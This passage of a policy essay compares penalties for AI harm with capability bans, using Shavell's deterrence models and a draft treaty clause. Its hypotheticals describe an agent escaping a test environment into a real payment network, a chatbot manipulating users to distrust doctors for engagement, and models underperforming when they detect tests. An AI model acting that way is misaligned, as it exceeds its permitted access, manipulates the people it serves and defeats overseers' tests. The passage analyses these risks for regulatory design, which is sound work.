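Heavy penalties for harm could also discourage useful work. Shavell (2003) shows in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law* that if people must pay more than the harm they cause, they will give up some activities that do more good than harm. He adds that this does not happen under a rule that penalises only undesirable acts, if courts apply it without error. A ban on harm that "may be expected" resembles such a rule, because it excuses harm that nobody could have foreseen. Courts would make mistakes about unfamiliar technology, so cautious companies would abandon some good projects, though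 probably far fewer than a ban on the technology would stop.

### The case for banning capabilities

A court can award money for a ruined harvest, but human extinction is irreversible and would leave nobody to award or receive compensation. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry guards against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

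Sceptics can reply that such percentages are guesses, and that a ban would also do irreversible harm if people died of diseases that better AI might have helped to cure. But a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. This is a good reason for caution if the danger is more than negligible, but a weaker one if the ban never ends, so Finke's question about exit conditions matters.

Regulators can also test a model before its release, whereas its harms appear only afterwards. The incidents of July 2026 weaken this argument, because agents attacked real companies during tests. Waiting until release to test a model may also be too late, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. Supporters of capability bans can respond by proposing earlier tests. Under the draft treaty, officials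 could demand copies of a model during a monitored training run and order a pause if its behaviour was worrying.

Earlier tests would still measure ability rather than harm. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, not risks, because the damage also depends on who uses a model and how well targets defend themselves. For example, a model that can break into old hospital computers is more dangerous in a country with many such computers.

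Finally, penalties for harm come after the harm. The threat of a penalty can still prevent harm, as laws against murder prevent some murders, but this depends on whether the penalty is large enough and whether the offender could pay it.

### How large a penalty would have to be

Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, compares penalties for acts with penalties for harm. In his example, an act brings someone a gain of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm of 100 exceeds the gain, so the act is undesirable. A penalty imposed only when harm occurs will deter the person only if they have at least 500 to lose, whereas a penalty always imposed for the act will deter a person with 50 to lose.

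The same reasoning applies to a company deciding whether to release a risky AI model. Let *g* be the company's gain, *q* the chance that the release causes a disaster, *p* the chance that an authority holds the company responsible, and *S* the penalty. A company that cares only about its average gain or loss will hold back under each rule if:

- the law penalises harm, and *qpS* is at least *g*
- the law penalises the release itself, and *pS* is at least *g*

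Suppose a release brings a gain of $10 billion, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance of being held responsible. The penalty for harm must then be at least $2 trillion ($10 billion / (0.01 × 0.5)) to offset the gain, while the penalty for the release itself needs to be only $20 billion ($10 billion / 0.5).

Microsoft and Google's owner Alphabet, two leading AI companies, are among the few companies that have ever been worth more than $2 trillion. But a company cannot pay a fine out of its market value, which mostly reflects the profits investors expect in future. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so a penalty larger than the company can pay adds little deterrence.

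Existing fines are much smaller. The EU AI Act caps fines at 7 per cent of annual turnover, so a $2 trillion fine would require a company to have turnover of about $29 trillion. Even a $20 billion fine would require about $286 billion.

The figures depend heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Penalty needed for harm | Penalty needed for the release |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 trillion | $20 billion |
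| The chance of being held responsible is 90% under both rules | $1.1 trillion | $11 billion |
| The chance of disaster is 10% | $200 billion | $20 billion |
| The company believes the chance of disaster is only 0.1% | $20 trillion | $20 billion |
| Authorities detect only 5% of forbidden releases | $2 trillion | $200 billion |

An optimistic company is especially hard to deter with a penalty for harm, because it expects never to pay it. Secrecy weakens a capability ban, because a company can hide a training run or an internal release more easily than a disaster. The two rules may therefore not have the same *p*. In this example, the penalty for a release would have to exceed the penalty for harm only if authorities detected fewer than one forbidden release in 200.

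The calculation also assumes that the company profits whether or not the disaster happens. A thief profits only if the theft succeeds, so the chance of harm affects the gain and the penalty equally, and $20 billion would be enough under either rule. Penalties for harm are therefore much better at deterring deliberate attackers than careless developers, at least if the attackers have money to lose. Executives who fear a ruinous loss more than they value an equal gain would also be easier to deter than the calculation implies.

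By Shavell's measure, which weighs gains against expected harm, deterring this release is desirable only if the disaster would cost more than $1 trillion. SB 53's threshold for property damage is $1 billion. A 1 per cent chance of a loss that size has an expected cost of $10 million, and few people would give up a $10 billion benefit to avoid it. The example therefore supports earlier intervention against catastrophes, but not against every harm that a large company could afford to repair.

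Penalising acts also has a drawback, because it punishes people who did no harm. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that in a simple model, penalties for acts deter risk-neutral offenders as well as penalties for harm do, but punish more people. If 1,000 companies released such models anyway, about ten releases would cause disasters. A rule against harm would penalise about five companies, while a rule against release would penalise about 500, nearly all of which had harmed nobody.

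To penalise an act before it causes harm, a government also has to know how dangerous the act is. In Shavell's example of an exposed live wire, officials who don't know how likely anyone is to step on it can still penalise an injury, but they cannot easily set the right penalty for leaving the wire exposed. AI developers usually know more about their models than governments do, which favours penalising harm after it occurs. But if the developers don't understand the danger either, the threat of a later penalty gives them little reason to change what they do.

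Shavell's third option is prevention. Fencing off a reservoir can be cheaper and more reliable than catching the people who pollute it. The draft treaty's monitored data centres serve a similar purpose, since they are meant to stop a forbidden training run rather than penalise it. Prevention matters even more between states, because a government may want military power so much that no fine would deter it, and no court can reliably collect trillions of dollars from a major power.

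### An AI clause modelled on Additional Protocol I

An effect-based ban for AI could borrow the words "intended, or may be expected" from Additional Protocol I. A short version might read:

> No Party shall use or release an advanced AI system, or permit anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, if this is intended, or may be expected, to cause or enable widespread, long-lasting or severe harm to people in another state. Harm may be expected if a competent developer or user, after reasonable testing and monitoring, would foresee a serious risk of it. The greater the harm, the less likely it needs to be for the risk to count as serious. Harms that share a cause count together.

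The second paragraph departs from the Protocol's term "expected", which probably means likely. If the clause used "expected" in that sense, it would allow a 1 per cent chance of disaster and so miss the catastrophes that most worry supporters of capability bans. "Use" covers tests as well as commercial services, and "enable" covers harm that other people do with the system.

For illustration, "widespread" could mean that harm reaches more than a million people, and "long-lasting" that it continues for at least three months. "Severe" could follow the figures in SB 53, which are more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

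Suppose a security company tells an AI agent to look for weaknesses in a copy of a foreign payment network, but the agent finds its way into the real network and disables it for two days. Thirty million people cannot pay by card, and businesses lose $3 billion. Nobody intended this, so a rule like ENMOD's would not apply. Under the AI clause, the company should have foreseen the risk if the agent had strong hacking skills and a way to reach the internet, especially after the incidents of July 2026. The company's home state would be in breach if it had permitted such tests without requiring reasonable precautions.

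In one hypothetical case, a developer publishes the weights of a model that can write malicious code. Criminals remove its safeguards and attack hospitals in several countries for eight months, disrupting the care of two million patients and causing 60 deaths. If the clause used only the word "cause", the developer could blame the criminals. The word "enable" removes that defence, but someone must still show that the developer should have foreseen harm on this scale. A few fraudulent emails are foreseeable for almost any model, while attacks on hospitals are foreseeable if tests had shown that the model could break into similar networks. The developer must judge this before publishing the weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

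**A chatbot gradually manipulates its users.** A chatbot learns that people return more often when it encourages their suspicions of doctors. Over three years, vaccination among its 40 million users falls by two percentage points, or 800,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them dies as a result, the chatbot has contributed to 80 deaths. The company may not have foreseen this at first, but each day it runs the system is a new use, so the clause would apply once reasonable monitoring would have revealed the danger. Proving that the chatbot contributed would be very hard, because vaccination rates also change for many other reasons.

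### What "or" and "and" change

The table applies three versions of the threshold to these cases and to two others. The last version follows the 2021 definition of ecocide.

| Case | Any one condition ("or") | All three ("and") | Severe plus one other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment network fails for two days | Above | Below | Above |
| Criminals attack hospitals for eight months | Above | Above | Above |
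| The chatbot contributes to 80 deaths, counted together | Above | Above | Above |
| The same deaths, counted separately | Above | Below | Below |
| A billing agent overcharges five million people by ten cents, once | Above | Below | Below |
| An agent causes a chemical explosion that kills 200 people in an afternoon | Above | Below | Below |

Requiring harm to be widespread, long-lasting and severe is a poor choice for AI, because software can do enormous damage quickly. That test excludes both the payment network case and the explosion case. Requiring only one of the three covers every serious case, but it also makes a trivial billing error a treaty violation, much as ENMOD's threshold covers thin ash over a wide area. The compromise borrowed from ecocide, which requires severe harm that is also widespread or long-lasting, excludes the billing error but also an incident that kills 200 people.

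The simplest fix is to keep "or" and define "widespread" and "long-lasting" so that they require more than trivial harm to each person. Drafters would also have to keep the rule that related harms are added together, because without it the manipulation case would depend on whether false beliefs about medicine count as harm before anyone falls ill.

### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

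Negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty made progress by asking governments to justify the weapons they wanted to keep. An AI treaty could likewise require each party's national law to make developers prove that they had no reason to expect a prohibited harm.

This seems fair in the payment case, because the security company has the agent's records and the victims do not. A company that kept no records should not benefit from their absence. The rule would also raise the chance of holding a developer responsible. In the earlier example, however, raising that chance from 50 to 90 per cent would still leave the necessary penalty for harm at $1.1 trillion.

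For open-weight models, the same rule could amount to a capability ban. A developer cannot prove that no criminal will ever find a serious misuse for files that anyone can copy and change. If it had to satisfy a regulator before publication, it would probably publish only weak models, and defenders would lose access to the stronger ones. The rule would avoid this if it required the developer to prove only that it had tested the model competently and acted on the results.

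The chatbot company is an intermediate case. Only the company has the conversations, so reversing the burden of proof would give it a strong reason to measure how its product affects people. But an innocent company might be unable to explain why vaccination had fallen among its users. Comparing them with similar people who did not use the chatbot would help, and the treaty could accept a well-designed comparison as sufficient proof of care.

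### Combining an effect with capability tests

A treaty could combine the two approaches by defining the harm that parties must prevent and using capability tests to decide when developers must take precautions. Companies' voluntary safety frameworks already work in a similar way, with certain test results triggering stronger security or a pause in deployment. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines a broad criterion with specific lists of chemicals for inspectors.

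The difficult step is to turn a harm threshold into a test score. Jackson and colleagues describe methods that estimate the number of attackers, how often they attack, their success rate and the damage from each successful attack. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack ten hospitals a year, 1 per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $20 million. The ten successful attacks would cause $200 million in losses a year. If a new model raised the success rate to 6 per cent, yearly losses would rise by $1 billion. A treaty with a $1 billion threshold could therefore require precautions for any model whose test results implied a success rate of 6 per cent or more.

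The number is less certain than it looks. If there were 200 criminal groups instead of 100, the trigger would fall to 3.5 per cent. Experts would also have to judge how success on a simulated network translates into success against a real hospital. Still, the calculation gives officials a reason for the trigger, which they would not have for a limit chosen only because it is easy to measure. They can also revise the trigger when they learn more about attackers or hospitals improve their defences.

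The tests would make the words "may be expected" easier to apply. A developer that released a model after it crossed the trigger could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the danger. A passing score should count as evidence of care only if the developer had tested honestly and had no other warning. If a passing score gave complete protection, developers would train their models to pass, and a model that detected the test might perform below its full ability.

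Research on liability gives some support for using both kinds of rule. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For an ordinary software failure, the developer often knows most and can pay, so a penalty for harm may be enough. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed the developer's wealth, which makes rules before release more valuable.

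Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that the best combination in his model imposes full liability for harm and taxes the risky activity only to make up for injurers who escape suit. The same logic seems to apply to AI developers who could not pay for all the harm from a disaster. They would still be liable for as much as they could pay, and duties before release would make up for the missing deterrence.

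This combination still depends on someone surviving to impose the penalty. Where the risk is extinction or a permanent loss of control, capability tests would have to trigger a halt, not just further precautions, and there are no past cases from which to calculate the threshold. The draft superintelligence treaty therefore sets conservative computing limits and provides for testing the smaller models it allows, so that officials can adjust the limits.

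Any such trigger would need frequent revision. The draft treaty provides for a review conference every three years, but Scher and colleagues think even this may be too slow for AI.
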